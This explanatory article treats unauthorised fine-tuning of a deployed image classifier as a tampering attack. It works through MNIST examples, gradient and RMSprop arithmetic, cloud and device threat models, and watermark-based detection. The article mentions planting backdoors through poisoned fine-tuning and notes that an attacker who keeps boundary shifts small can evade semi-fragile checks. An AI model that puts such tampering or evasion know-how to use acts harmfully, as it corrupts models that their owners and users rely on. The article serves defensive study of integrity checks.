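# Fine-tuning a trained classifier on a small batch of new data as a model-modification attack

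## What is fine-tuning, and who can do it to a deployed classifier?

A classifier is a model that assigns each input one label from a fixed set, such as a digit for a handwritten character or a name for a face. Most image classifiers are neural networks, whose predictions depend on their weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Training can resume at any time. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model, usually on much less data than the original training used.

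Developers routinely fine-tune their own models to correct mistakes or adapt them to new data. Fine-tuning becomes an attack when an outsider does it to a model already in use. In *TamperNN*, Le Merrer and Trédan (2019) count any change to the weights as an attack if neither the model's creator nor its operator made it. In one of their tests, they retrained digit classifiers on just 300 images. The running example here is a classifier of handwritten digits, which is small enough to follow in detail.

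### A network that reads digits

The images come from MNIST, a collection of digits handwritten by US Census Bureau employees and high-school students. It has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each a grid of 28 by 28 greyscale pixels. The online textbook Neural Networks and Deep Learning describes a network for this task that takes 784 numbers, one for the darkness of each pixel, and outputs ten, one for each digit.

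A neural network has layers of simple units between its input and output. Each unit multiplies every incoming number by a weight, adds the products and its own constant, called the bias, and passes the result through a fixed function to the next layer. Training adjusts both the weights and the biases. Even a classifier with no layers in between needs 784 × 10 = 7,840 weights and ten biases. From here on, "weights" includes biases. The simplest of the three digit-recognition networks that Le Merrer and Trédan trained has 669,706 weights. Reading them gives almost no idea of how the network will label an image, which is part of why a change to them can go unnoticed.

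The ten numbers that come out are logits, raw scores that can be negative and need not add up to anything in particular. The softmax function turns them into probabilities. It raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the total, so that for class j

pⱼ = exp(zⱼ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z₁₀)).

A three-class example from Dive into Deep Learning's *Softmax Regression* is easy to adapt to digits. Suppose the only candidates are 3, 5 and 8, and an image gets the logits 1.0, 2.2 and 0.3. The exponentials are 2.72, 9.03 and 1.35, and dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 0.21, 0.69 and 0.10, so the predicted label is 5. Softmax preserves the order of the logits, so the class with the highest logit always gets the highest probability. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change them.

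A decision boundary is the set of inputs for which the gap between the top two class scores is zero. If somebody gradually redraws a handwritten 5 into a 3, the image crosses the boundary between those two classes at some point. In a network with no hidden layers (the layers between input and output), the boundaries are flat. Hidden layers let the boundaries curve, and in a real digit network the boundaries run through a 784-dimensional space, so nobody can draw them.

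Test accuracy is the share of test images that get the right label. Le Merrer and Trédan's plainest network scored 98.49%, or 151 mistakes in 10,000 images. The test images come from different writers than the training images, so the figure reflects how well the network classifies unfamiliar handwriting, but only if the test images aren't used in training. Le Merrer and Trédan took their 300 fine-tuning images from the test set, so strictly speaking, those 300 were no longer test images.

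### How training moves the weights

Training adjusts a classifier's weights to reduce a loss, a number that changes smoothly with the weights and gets smaller as the predictions improve. People care about accuracy, but it is a poor guide for training because a slight change to the weights usually leaves every label the same, so you can't tell from accuracy which direction would help.

Classifiers are usually trained with cross-entropy loss, which for a single image is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gave the correct class. In the example above, if the image is a 5, the loss is −log 0.69, or about 0.37. If it is an 8, the loss is −log 0.10, or about 2.30. The loss is highest when the network is confident and wrong. It never quite reaches zero, so training on an image the network already labels correctly still changes the weights somewhat.

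The gradient measures that pull. It lists, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would change if that weight increased slightly. At the output, the gradient for each logit is simply the predicted probability minus the true one. For an image of a 5, this gives 0.21 for the class 3, −0.31 for the class 5 and 0.10 for the class 8. Moving the logits against the gradient raises the score for 5 and lowers the scores for 3 and 8 in proportion to the probability wrongly assigned to each. Back-propagation extends the calculation to the rest of the network by applying the chain rule of calculus one layer at a time, from the output back towards the input. This gives all 669,706 entries without testing each weight separately.

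Then comes the update:

new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

or, in symbols, w′ = w − η∇L(w). The learning rate η sets how far the weights move. With a learning rate of 0.1, a weight of 0.80 whose gradient entry is 0.5 becomes 0.75. For a small step the loss changes by roughly −η‖∇L‖², which can't be positive, and this is why the rule works. But the estimate treats the loss as a straight slope. If the learning rate is too large the step overshoots and the loss can go up, while a very small one makes training crawl.

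Computing the gradient over all 60,000 images before every update would be slow, so training averages the gradients over a small random group of images, called a batch, updates the weights, and repeats with the next batch. An epoch is one pass through the whole training set. With batches of ten images, an epoch on MNIST has 6,000 updates. When Le Merrer and Trédan describe fine-tuning as retraining on "a small batch of new data", they mean all 300 images. Below, "batch" means the group of images used for a single update.

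### The same rule from a different starting point

Ordinary training starts from random weights. Fine-tuning applies the same update rule to weights produced by earlier training, but computes the gradient from different data. If only the new images are used, the original 60,000 no longer contribute to the gradient.

Textbooks mostly present fine-tuning as a way to adapt a model to a new task. Dive into Deep Learning's *Fine-Tuning*, for example, takes a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than ten million photographs, and trains it on 2,000 pictures to tell hot dogs from other food. The old output layer scores the wrong classes, so a new one with random weights replaces it. The new layer trains at ten times the learning rate of the layers below, whose weights are already good and need only small adjustments.

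Someone who tampers with a digit classifier doesn't need to replace the output layer, because the ten classes stay the same, and every weight starts from its trained value. The fine-tuning also takes little compute. Le Merrer and Trédan's simplest network was originally trained for ten epochs, or 600,000 passes of an image through the network. One epoch on 300 images takes one two-thousandth as many passes, or 30 updates with batches of ten.

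### Four kinds of network

The update rule is the same for every architecture, but the weights serve different functions in each. Fine-tuning experiments often use the same few architectures.

A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) is the plain network described so far, in which every unit in one layer connects to every unit in the next. Its structure does not encode which pixels are neighbours.

A convolutional network (CNN) slides small filters across the image and uses the same weights at every position, so a filter that responds to a short vertical stroke does so wherever the stroke appears. Le Merrer and Trédan's CNN has 710,218 weights, about as many as their MLP. VGG16, a larger CNN for photographs that they also tested, has about 138 million.

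A recurrent network reads its input in sequence, applying the same weights at every step and carrying an internal state from each step to the next. In *A Simple Way to Initialize Recurrent Networks of Rectified Linear Units*, Le, Jaitly and Hinton (2015) fed MNIST digits to such networks one pixel at a time and had them predict the label after the last of the 784 pixels. Because signals tend to fade or blow up over so many steps, they proposed the IRNN, a simple recurrent network whose state-to-state weights start as the identity matrix (ones on the diagonal, zeros elsewhere), so that the state carries over unchanged when there is no new input. The IRNN got 3% of the test digits wrong, compared with 34% for the more elaborate LSTM, though they acknowledged that better tuning might have helped the LSTM.

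They also searched for the best learning rate for each network, which on this task was 0.01 for the LSTM and 0.00000001 for the IRNN. A learning rate that is modest for one architecture may therefore be very large for another, so a comparison that fine-tunes several architectures at the same rate may not treat them alike. Le Merrer and Trédan's IRNN also needed about 900 epochs to reach its best accuracy, while their MLP and CNN needed ten.

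*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) later introduced the vision transformer. This model cuts each image into square patches, turns every patch into a vector and passes the sequence through a transformer, the architecture behind language models, which lets information pass between any two patches. Apart from the patches, very little in the design reflects the layout of an image, so the network has to learn spatial relations from a lot of data. Vision transformers trained only on ImageNet's standard 1.3 million images, without strong regularisation (techniques that restrain a model from fitting its training data too closely), were a few percentage points less accurate than comparable CNNs, but they matched or beat the CNNs when trained on 14 million to 300 million images. The paper's three versions have between 86 million and 632 million weights. Few users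 could train one from scratch, so they normally take a version that someone else has trained and fine-tune it on a smaller dataset.

### Who can reach the weights

Security research commonly distinguishes black-box access, which means sending images to a classifier and reading the labels it returns, from white-box access, which includes the weights. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, sorts attacks on machine learning partly by the attacker's knowledge and capabilities. Fine-tuning requires white-box access because back-propagation runs through the weights. To fine-tune a deployed model, someone has to get a copy of its weights and later replace the originals with the altered ones. The training in between can happen on any computer.

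Several parties could fine-tune a deployed classifier. *VerIDeep* (He, Zhang and Lee, 2018) describes a customer who pays a cloud company to run a finished model. The customer uploads the model, and the company stores it and sets up an address where end users send their inputs. An intruder could swap the model during the upload or break into the cloud storage. The host, meaning the party or device that stores and runs the model, can read and overwrite the file without breaking in.

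He and colleagues give the host a financial motive. It could secretly compress a customer's model to save space, and they cite a case in which compression made VGG16 49 times smaller with a 0.33% loss in accuracy. Fine-tuning alone saves no space, because the retrained model is as large as before, so a host would need another reason to do it. An intruder who wants the model to make particular mistakes has a more obvious motive. In their example, an attacker retrains a traffic-sign classifier to misread stop signs, then replaces the original with it. This threat model is based on known weaknesses in cloud systems, and it shows that such changes are possible, not how often they happen.

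Le Merrer and Trédan are also concerned with devices. When a model ships inside a car, robot or household gadget, its weights are stored on the device, and anyone who has the device or has broken into its software may be able to replace them.

The owner, the party that trained or commissioned the model and decides what it should do, often has less access to the deployed model than the attacker does. Inspecting the memory of thousands of devices in the field is seldom practical, and in the cloud the owner may have no way to open the stored file. The owner can ask the host for a hash (a short string computed from the weights, which in practice changes if any of them changes), but a dishonest host can keep the original file and report its hash. The owner therefore has to check the model by querying it.

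How much a query reveals depends on the service. He and colleagues assume that each query returns a score for every class. Le Merrer and Trédan assume that it returns only the label, partly because some services withhold the probabilities to stop outsiders from using them to copy the model. Withholding them can also hide a change from the owner. If fine-tuning cut the probability of 5 in the earlier example from 0.69 to 0.40 and left the 3 and the 8 at 0.30 each, the label would still be 5, and an owner who saw only labels would notice nothing. The owner normally still has the original model, including its weights, and can give both models the same image and compare their outputs. Methods for checking a deployed model start from this comparison.

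## How do a few hundred examples change the weights and the predictions?

A classifier's errors on the new images determine how its weights change. The new weights then change the scores of every other image, including images it was never trained on. For one small update, a few lines of calculus give both changes.

### Errors set the gradient

The rule that each logit's gradient is the predicted probability minus the true one is easy to derive. For an image whose correct class is y, the cross-entropy loss with the softmax written out is

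L = −z_y + log(exp(z₁) + … + exp(z₁₀)).

Now differentiate with respect to a single logit zₖ. The term −z_y contributes −1 if k is the correct class and nothing otherwise. The logarithm contributes exp(zₖ) divided by the sum of all the exponentials, which is just pₖ. So

∂L/∂zₖ = pₖ − yₖ,

where yₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others.

If the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.999, that class's entry in the gradient is −0.001. If it gives the correct class only 0.02, the entry is −0.98, which is 980 times as large. Correct but low-confidence predictions also contribute, so an image of a 5 that gets 0.55 for class 5 is classified correctly but has an entry of −0.45.

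Back-propagation multiplies these errors by the sensitivity of each logit to each weight. In the output layer, the gradient for the weight between hidden unit i and class k is (pₖ − yₖ)hᵢ, where hᵢ is the unit's output for that image.

Le Merrer and Trédan describe fine-tuning as adapting the model to its prediction errors on the new batch. There would have been few such errors. In a random 300 of the test images, their MLP would mislabel 4.5 on average (an error rate of 1.51%), their CNN 2.0 (0.68%) and their IRNN 2.4 (0.81%). If the MLP gets five wrong, giving the correct class an average probability of 0.1 on those five and 0.995 on each of the other 295, the five mistakes contribute 4.5 to the total error and the 295 correctly classified images about 1.5. With the plain update rule, the five mislabelled images would then supply three-quarters of the error behind the first pass.

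### What one step does to an input outside the batch

With two labels, 0 and 1, the classifier can use a single logit f(x). It predicts 1 when f(x) is positive, and its probability for label 1 is p = 1/(1 + exp(−f)). The derivative of the loss with respect to f is again p − y.

One step on an example x moves the weights by −η(p − y)∇f(x), where ∇f(x) lists how sensitive the logit is to each weight. Another input x′ has its own list of sensitivities, ∇f(x′). Its logit changes by roughly the movement of each weight times its sensitivity to that weight, added up over all the weights:

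f_new(x′) − f_old(x′) ≈ −η (p − y) ∇f(x)·∇f(x′).

The dot denotes the inner product, which is the sum of the products of matching entries. This inner product is called the neural tangent kernel. It is large and positive when the two inputs' scores depend on the same weights in the same way, zero when they depend on different weights, and negative when changing the weights to raise one score lowers the other. The prediction for an input outside the fine-tuning batch flips if the change in its logit has the opposite sign to the current logit and a larger magnitude.

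A classifier with two weights and no bias illustrates this. Its logit is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, so ∇f(x) is x, and the kernel is the inner product of the two inputs. The rule is exact here because the logit is linear in the weights. The weights start at w = (1, −1), and we take one step at learning rate 0.5 on x = (1, 2), whose label is 1. The logit is 1 − 2 = −1, so p = 0.269 and the error is −0.731. The gradient is −0.731 × (1, 2) = (−0.731, −1.462), and subtracting half of it gives w = (1.366, −0.269).

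| Input | Inner product with (1, 2) | Logit before | Change | Logit after | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2), the trained example | 5 | −1 | +1.83 | +0.83 | 0 → 1 |
| (1, 1.5) | 4 | −0.5 | +1.46 | +0.96 | 0 → 1 |
| (−1, 1) | 1 | −2 | +0.37 | −1.63 | stays 0 |
| (2, −1) | 0 | +3 | 0 | +3 | stays 1 |
| (−1, −2) | −5 | +1 | −1.83 | −0.83 | 1 → 0 |

Every change in the table is 0.366 times the inner product. The classifier wasn't trained on (1, 1.5), but that input's label flips because it resembles the trained example and was close to the decision boundary. The score for (−1, 1) changes a little, and its label stays the same. Equivalently, the step rotates the boundary from x₂ = x₁ to x₂ = 5.08x₁, and every input in the two wedges between those lines gets a new label.

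Pixel values in digit images run from 0 to 1, so the inner product of two images can't be negative, and the bias adds 1 to the kernel for every pair. In a network with no hidden layers, a step on an image of a 5 therefore raises the score for class 5 on every image, even one that has no inked pixels in common with it. In the earlier example, the errors were 0.21 for class 3, −0.31 for class 5 and 0.10 for class 8. At a learning rate of 0.01, an image outside the training batch whose kernel with the trained image is 50 gains 0.155 on its score for 5 and loses 0.105 on its score for 3. If 3 was the top class and 5 was second by less than 0.26, the prediction changes from 3 to 5.

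### Which digits move together

With hidden layers and many classes the formula needs matrices, but the ingredients stay the same. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, a doctoral thesis, writes the change in the log-probabilities of an untouched input x′ as

Δ log p(x′) ≈ −η A(x′) K(x′, x) (p(x) − y).

K is the kernel, now a table with one entry for each pair of logits. A is the matrix I − 1pᵀ. It subtracts the average logit change, weighted by the current probabilities, from each logit's change, so an equal rise in every logit has no effect on the predictions. The formula's error shrinks with the square of the learning rate.

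Ren tried this on MNIST, with a large learning rate to make the effect visible. One step on an image of a 4 raised the probability of class 4 on that image and on an image of a 9, but barely changed the predictions for a 0. Over a full training run, digits that look alike to people, 4 and 9 as well as 5 and 8, kept influencing each other strongly. Ren also found strong pairings between digits that don't look alike, 6 and 7 as well as 2 and 5, so visual similarity is an unreliable guide to which predictions a given batch will disturb.

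The correct labels determine whether the disturbance does harm. Ren sorts pairs of examples into three kinds. Interchangeable examples carry nearly the same information, orthogonal examples hardly affect each other, and examples are contradictory when learning either one lowers the model's confidence in the right answer on the other. In the table above, (2, −1) is orthogonal to the trained example. If the correct label of (1, 1.5) is 1, the step fixed a mistake. If the correct label is 0, the step introduced a mistake, and (1, 1.5) and the trained example are contradictory.

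Researchers have recently applied the same analysis to language models, which behave like classifiers with many classes because they pick each next piece of text from a fixed vocabulary. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) offers it as a possible explanation for a known fault in which a fine-tuned model answers one question with phrases or facts it learned for another. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) uses the formula to analyze how training on one prompt affects a model's response to another, in an attempt to reduce needless refusals.

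### How many updates, and how large

One epoch on 300 images takes three updates at a batch size of 128 (two full batches and one of 44), or ten at a batch size of 32. An epoch on the original 60,000 images takes 469 updates at a batch size of 128. Le Merrer and Trédan probably used that batch size to train the original MLP, which they took from the example scripts of Keras, a widely used deep-learning library. The script, copied in Debian's *mnist_mlp.md*, sets the batch size to 128 and loads an optimiser called RMSprop. Le Merrer and Trédan don't give the optimiser, learning rate or number of epochs for the fine-tuning.

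Three RMSprop updates can harm a network that already classifies more than 98% of its images correctly. With the plain update rule and a modest learning rate, three updates would often be harmless, because small errors produce small gradients, which produce small steps. RMSprop divides each gradient by a running measure of its recent magnitude, so small gradients can still produce large steps.

Geoffrey Hinton proposed RMSprop in an online course and never published it, according to *An overview of gradient descent optimization algorithms* (2016). For each weight, the method keeps a running average v of the squared gradient g, and divides the step by the square root of that average:

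v ← 0.9v + 0.1g²

w ← w − ηg/√v

A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. The idea is to give weights with habitually small gradients a fair share of the movement. But v starts at zero. After the first batch it equals 0.1g², so the first step is

ηg/√(0.1g²) = ±η/√0.1 ≈ ±3.16η.

The size of the gradient cancels out, so every weight with a non-negligible gradient moves by about 3.16 times the learning rate. Only the direction of the move depends on the data.

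The Keras documentation page *RMSprop* has an example that makes this easy to check. A variable starts at 10, the loss is half its square (so the gradient equals the variable), and the learning rate is 0.1. After one step the variable is 9.683772, a move of 0.316. If the variable starts at 0.01 instead, almost at the minimum, it moves practically the same distance, lands near −0.3, and the loss increases more than 900-fold. Similarly, the better a classifier already fits, the more its first step overshoots.

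The two-weight classifier also behaves differently under RMSprop. At a learning rate of 0.1, both weights increase by 0.316, giving (1.316, −0.684). The score of the trained example (1, 2) rises from −1 to −0.05, so its label is still wrong. The score of (1, 1.5), which was not trained on, rises to +0.29, and its label flips. The score of (2, −1), which the plain rule did not change, rises from 3 to 3.32. RMSprop rescales each weight's update separately, so the weights no longer move along the gradient, and the inner product of the two gradients no longer gives the change in score.

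At Keras's default learning rate of 0.001, the first step moves each weight by 0.0032. If the gradient stayed the same, the second and third steps would move it by 0.0023 and 0.0019, for a total of 0.0074 after three steps and 0.017 after ten. These changes are small, but each weight moves in the direction that lowers the loss on the batch, so their effects on the batch's scores add up, whereas the effects of random changes would mostly cancel. If all 669,706 weights of the MLP were equally influential, these changes would shift a logit about 800 times as far as random changes of the same size typically do.

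The network's mistakes also have less influence on the update. Suppose again that the MLP misclassifies five of the 300 images. With batches of 32, there is a 57% chance that the first batch contains none of the five. The first step, which is usually the largest, would then be based on the small remaining errors on images the network already classifies correctly, but it would be about as large as if the network had misclassified them all.

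The factor of 3.16 assumes that the running averages start from zero. A developer who saved them along with the weights can resume where the original training stopped. The old averages then keep the steps small if the new gradients are small. An attacker who copies only the weights from a device doesn't have the old averages, so theirs start from zero.

Adam, probably the best-known relative of RMSprop, has a milder version of the problem. Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, correct for the zero start by dividing the running average by one minus the decay factor raised to the number of steps, which brings the first step down to the learning rate itself. They found that without the correction, decay factors close to 1 lead to very large steps and often to divergence. (With a decay of 0.999, the uncorrected first step would be 31.6 times the learning rate.)

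The correction fixes the size of the step, but the step still does not scale with the gradient. In *Revisiting the Initial Steps in Adaptive Gradient Descent Optimization*, Abuduweili and Liu (2024) trained a transformer to translate German into English and found that Adam's first update was far larger than that of plain gradient descent, although its learning rate was a hundred times smaller. Their network started from random weights, where gradients can be small because the loss is nearly flat. The same arithmetic applies to a trained classifier, whose gradients are small because it is mostly right. The usual precaution is a warm-up, meaning a very low learning rate for the first updates.

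### Fitting the batch and forgetting the rest

The MLP has more than 2,200 weights for each of the 300 images, enough to fit those images exactly, including smudges and labelling mistakes. Fitting such details is called overfitting, and it lowers the loss on the training examples without improving predictions on other images.

Ren tracked a network's predictions for individual examples during training. The data were artificial points from three overlapping clusters, and some points had a label that did not match their cluster. For those points, the prediction first moved towards the label that the surrounding points suggested, then towards the point's own label. By the end of training, the network had nearly memorised all the labels. Ren explains this using the terms of the formula above. Early on, the combined errors of the many neighbours outweigh the error of the one point whose label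 differs. Once the network fits the neighbours, their errors shrink towards zero, and the point's own error drives the change in its prediction.

A trained classifier is already past that early stage when fine-tuning begins. It fits most of the familiar digits, so by Ren's reasoning they should do very little to counteract the effect of an odd or mislabelled image among the 300 on the weights.

Catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new data destroys what a network learned from old data, happens because the original images no longer contribute to the gradient. Near the end of the original training, the gradients of the 60,000 images roughly cancel, so a change that would help some images would hurt others about as much. Fine-tuning on new images alone removes that balance. If an update increases the error on an old image, that increase has no effect on the next update.

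In the two-weight example, including original training data in the batch fixes this. Suppose (1, 1.5), with label 0, was in the original training data and is now in the batch with (1, 2). Its error is 0.378, opposite in sign to the new example's error. Averaging the two gradients and using the same learning rate gives w = (1.088, −0.776). The logit of (1, 1.5) is then −0.08, so it keeps its label. Averaging halves the new example's contribution, but that alone would not have been enough, because half the original step still moves the logit of (1, 1.5) to +0.23. The classifier now learns more slowly, though. The new example's logit rises only from −1 to −0.46, and the classifier still mislabels it.

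Developers can mix old data into a fine-tuning run for this reason, but someone who has taken a model off a device may not have any of that data.

How much forgetting to expect depends on how far the weights move and in which directions. Near a minimum of the original loss its gradient is close to zero, so the leading term in the damage is

ΔL ≈ ½ ΔwᵀHΔw,

where Δw is the movement of the weights and H is the matrix of second derivatives, which measures how sharply the loss curves. Twice the movement in the same direction costs about four times as much. Directions in which the loss is nearly flat cost almost nothing, so a network can travel some distance along them and lose hardly any accuracy.

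The effect also depends on which classes are in the batch. If all 300 images were 5s, every gradient would push the bias for class 5 upwards, and the predictions for every image would shift towards 5. Le Merrer and Trédan drew their images at random from the whole test set, so all ten digits were very likely present in similar numbers. A balanced batch like this skews the predictions less than a batch of 5s would, but their MLP still lost about one percentage point of accuracy.

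### Why the one-step rule stops working

Each step changes the weights less as the error falls, so multiplying the first step's change by the number of steps overestimates the total. In the two-weight example, that estimate puts the logit of (1, 2) at 17.3 after ten plain steps, but it reaches only 3.23 because the error falls from 0.731 to about 0.04. The logits of (1, 1.5) and (−1, 1), which were not trained on, end at 2.88 and −1.15. Since the loss never quite reaches zero, training on the same example would eventually flip the prediction for (−1, 1), but it would take about 3,200 steps.

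The kernel of a linear classifier is constant, so only the error needs recalculating. In a network with hidden layers, the kernel changes too, because the sensitivities depend on the weights. The smallest example has one weight in each of two layers, so f = abx and the kernel is (a² + b²)xx′. Raising both weights from 1 to 1.5 increases the kernel from 2xx′ to 4.5xx′, so the same error moves the prediction for an input outside the batch more than twice as far. The kernel also changes abruptly when units switch on or off.

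The kernel barely changes if the network is sufficiently wide, starts from suitable random weights and trains at a small learning rate, according to *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025), a paper on models that handle both images and text. Practical networks may not meet these conditions. For short fine-tuning runs, the paper relies on a weaker hypothesis, which it calls reasonable, that the relative influence of examples on one another stays roughly what it was during the original training.

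Ren's measurements on MNIST support that weaker version. The size of the kernel changed a lot after the first 30 epochs, but the ranking of which digits a given digit affected most stayed fairly stable. Ren also compares the last stretch of the run, from epoch 800 to 1,000, to fine-tuning. If the stable ranking carries over to other networks, the original model's kernel can indicate which inputs a batch is likely to disturb even after it can no longer predict how much their outputs will change. Ren limits the first-order argument to short stretches at a small learning rate. An RMSprop run whose first steps are 3.16 times the learning rate may soon exceed those limits.

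### What fine-tuning provably leaves alone

Some weights can't change during fine-tuning. The gradient for a first-layer weight is proportional to the value of its input pixel, so if a corner pixel is zero in all 300 images, the 512 weights that connect it to the MLP's first hidden layer keep their exact values. This holds for the plain rule and for RMSprop, unless the optimiser also uses weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each step.

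In a CNN, a filter of K by K weights slides over a feature map, the grid of numbers it receives as input. The filter can be described by its frequency components, each of which measures how strongly the weights vary from one position to the next at a particular rate. In *Towards the Resistance of Neural Network Watermarking to Fine-tuning*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) proved that if the feature map has the same value everywhere, a step of gradient descent leaves some of these components unchanged. For a map of M by N positions, they are the components at frequencies (u, v) where u is one of M/K, 2M/K, …, (K − 1)M/K, or v is one of N/K, 2N/K, …, (K − 1)N/K.

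The proof uses Fourier analysis, but a small example shows why. On a constant map, every weight in the filter multiplies the same number wherever the filter sits, so every weight gets the same gradient. A row of three weights such as (0.2, −0.5, 0.1) might become (0.0, −0.7, −0.1), which changes their average but not the differences between them. The protected components depend only on those differences, because at their frequencies a constant added to all the weights sums to zero across the filter.

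The proof holds only if the filter moves one position at a time and the map wraps around at its edges, so that a filter leaving on the right re-enters on the left. It covers plain gradient descent, but not RMSprop or Adam. It also assumes that feature maps are constant, but real ones vary. For maps that vary only slowly across the image, Tang and colleagues show that the components stay approximately stable, at the whole-number frequencies nearest to the exact ones.

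That guarantee doesn't extend to the filters inside an ordinary CNN, because their inputs contain edges and fine texture. Tang and colleagues therefore added a side branch to the main network. A filter at the branch's entrance passes only the slowest variation to 256 convolutional filters, which carry the protected components. They tested the branch on two standard CNNs, AlexNet and ResNet-18. They trained both on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, then fine-tuned them on two other image collections. In all four combinations of network and collection, every protected component still matched the original with a cosine similarity of at least 0.995, where 1 means perfect alignment.

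Their purpose was to let an owner recognise a stolen model after the thief has fine-tuned it. An owner who wants to detect fine-tuning of a deployed model instead needs something that reliably changes when the model is fine-tuned. The protected components can match almost perfectly even when the classifier's main network now assigns different labels, so a match is evidence of where the model came from but not that its predictions are intact.

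## When does retraining count as tampering?

To tell maintenance from an attack, Le Merrer and Trédan look at who made the change and when, because the update rule can be the same for both. If an owner and an intruder fine-tune the same weights on the same 300 images with the same settings, they get the same new classifier.

The researchers tried five modifications on digit classifiers. One plants a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only on inputs containing a chosen trigger, and another inserts a watermark, a hidden mark that identifies the model's owner. They describe the other three, fine-tuning, quantization and compression, as standard operations on trained models. Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits (8 instead of 32 in their test), and developers often do it before release so that a model fits on its device. Their compression method sets small weights to zero.

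Le Merrer and Trédan argue that once an operator has deployed a model designed for a precise purpose on its devices, anyone else who quantizes, compresses or fine-tunes it is tampering with it. Routine operations count too, because even a small, crude change can move the decision boundaries. In their toy network with three hidden layers, subtracting 0.1 from the first-layer weights was enough to put some points in the wrong class.

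The paper's definition of an attack depends on who acted, but its formal detection problem depends only on whether the deployed model still gives every input its original label, so the two can give different results. For example, setting only the smallest weights of the paper's MLP (those below 0.003) to zero left test accuracy at 98.49%, and the paper treats the original and modified models as indistinguishable on the test set. This change is an attack by the paper's definition, but a check based on the test images would miss it.

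The creator's check can also raise an alarm when nobody has attacked the model. This happens if the operator fine-tunes it with authority but forgets to tell the creator. Le Merrer and Trédan hold that false alarms can't happen if the original model is deterministic, because a changed label shows tampering by definition. This is true only while the creator knows about every authorised change.

### Authority, intent and effect

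Tampering can be judged by authority (whether the party entitled to decide about the model permitted the change), intent (whether the person who made the change wanted the model to misbehave), or effect (whether the predictions got worse). These tests can lead to different conclusions even in ordinary cases.

| Case | Authorised? | Meant to cause errors? | Worse predictions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's update | Yes | No | Possibly |
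| Host's well-meant retraining | No | No | Possibly |
| Host's cost-saving change | No | No | Often only slightly |
| Intruder's retraining that raises accuracy | No | Unknown | Not on average |

Suppose the owner of a digit classifier retrains it on 300 forms from a new scanner, and accuracy falls by a percentage point. This is a bad release, although the effect test alone would classify it as an attack. The owner knows when the change happened and can restore the old version.

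Now suppose the cloud company that hosts the classifier notices the scanner problem first and fixes it without asking the owner. The host means well, and accuracy on the new forms may improve. But the owner may have promised customers an error rate measured on the old weights, and that figure no longer describes the model they are using. The owner's next update, built from the original weights, will also silently undo the host's fix. Under the authority test, this is tampering, which seems right even though the host deserves little blame.

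A host that secretly compresses a customer's model doesn't want it to make mistakes, but He and colleagues still treat the compression as a breach of the service agreement. The loss they describe is mainly financial, because the customer pays for more computing resources than the host supplies. Some compression methods retrain the smaller network to recover lost accuracy, so fine-tuning can be part of the same breach. A test that judges tampering by its effect on accuracy might well miss it.

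An intruder who raises accuracy is the hardest case for the effect test. If retraining raises the MLP's accuracy from 98.49% to 98.60%, the model classifies 11 more images in 10,000 correctly. That gain could be the net result of 40 corrected labels and 29 new mistakes, and the owner doesn't know where the 29 are. The intruder could also be using the improvement to hide a backdoor. Even if not, they have shown that they can overwrite the model, and their next version may be worse.

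Tampering is best defined by whether the person who retrained the model had the authority to do so, because this test gives a clear answer in all four cases and doesn't require anyone to guess a motive from the model's 669,706 parameters. Intent still matters for blame, and the effect on predictions matters for how quickly the owner has to act.

The authority test depends on clear permissions. Le Merrer and Trédan exempt the operator, but a cloud company operates its customers' models in the everyday sense, so the exemption must mean an authorised operator, or it would cover every host. A developer can also give broad permission by publishing a model for anyone to adapt. Fine-tuning a downloaded copy then isn't tampering, but installing that copy on somebody else's device without permission is.

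### Should a check ignore ordinary fine-tuning?

Some researchers think a definition this strict is impractical. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) note in *Semi-Fragile Neural Network Watermarking Based on Adversarial Examples* that models go through various modifications during transmission and use. They think a check should tolerate accidental modifications and detect only malicious tampering, and they count fine-tuning, pruning (removing weights) and quantization as accidental.

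Semi-fragile watermarks depart from earlier work on fragile watermarks, which tie information to a model so that any change to the weights destroys that information. Gao, Cheng and Yin (2024) explain in *A Survey of Fragile Model Watermarking* that researchers often test fragile watermarks by fine-tuning, pruning or quantizing a model and checking whether the watermark reveals the change. A fragile watermark should therefore raise an alarm after ordinary fine-tuning, while a semi-fragile one should not.

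There are good reasons for a check to tolerate some changes to a model. Gao and colleagues point out that a check shouldn't react when somebody edits a comment in the model's file, even though the edit would change a hash of the whole file. An owner who gets alarms after every routine conversion will probably start to ignore them.

Yuan and colleagues' method uses specially made inputs whose labels should survive ordinary processing but not an attack. In Gao and colleagues' account, the method creates each input X by minimising

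L(F(X), T) + α‖S(X) − S(M)‖,

where F(X) is the network's output, T is the label the input should have, S(X) is its list of logits and S(M) is the logits of a natural image with that label. The two terms together balance closeness to a decision boundary against resemblance to a natural image. An input right next to the boundary flips after almost any change to the weights. One whose logits resemble a natural image's usually lies deeper inside its class and survives small changes. The number α sets the balance.

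Yuan and colleagues report detecting malicious tampering with up to 100% accuracy and tolerating accidental modifications with more than 75% accuracy. The second figure is a lower bound, but it still allows quite a few false alarms. Gao and colleagues also warn that it is hard to choose settings that separate benign from malicious changes in different situations. Zhaoxia Yin is an author of both papers, so this warning doesn't come from a rival group.

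Fine-tuning can also be a means of attack. He et al. list fine-tuning on poisoned data among the methods for planting a backdoor. A harmless run and a hostile one can use the same optimiser, learning rate and number of images, and differ only in what the images show. The special inputs detect how the decision boundaries move, which is at best indirect evidence of motive. They may therefore miss an attacker who keeps the movement small and flag an honest host who retrains the model clumsily.

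Tolerance is best understood as permission from the owner. If the owner has agreed that the host may quantize the model and adapt it to local data, a check that ignores those changes avoids false alarms. Without that agreement, the same check is designed to overlook tampering. The dispute over benign fine-tuning is therefore partly about what owners have allowed, which no choice of α can settle.

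### Erasing marks and repairing models

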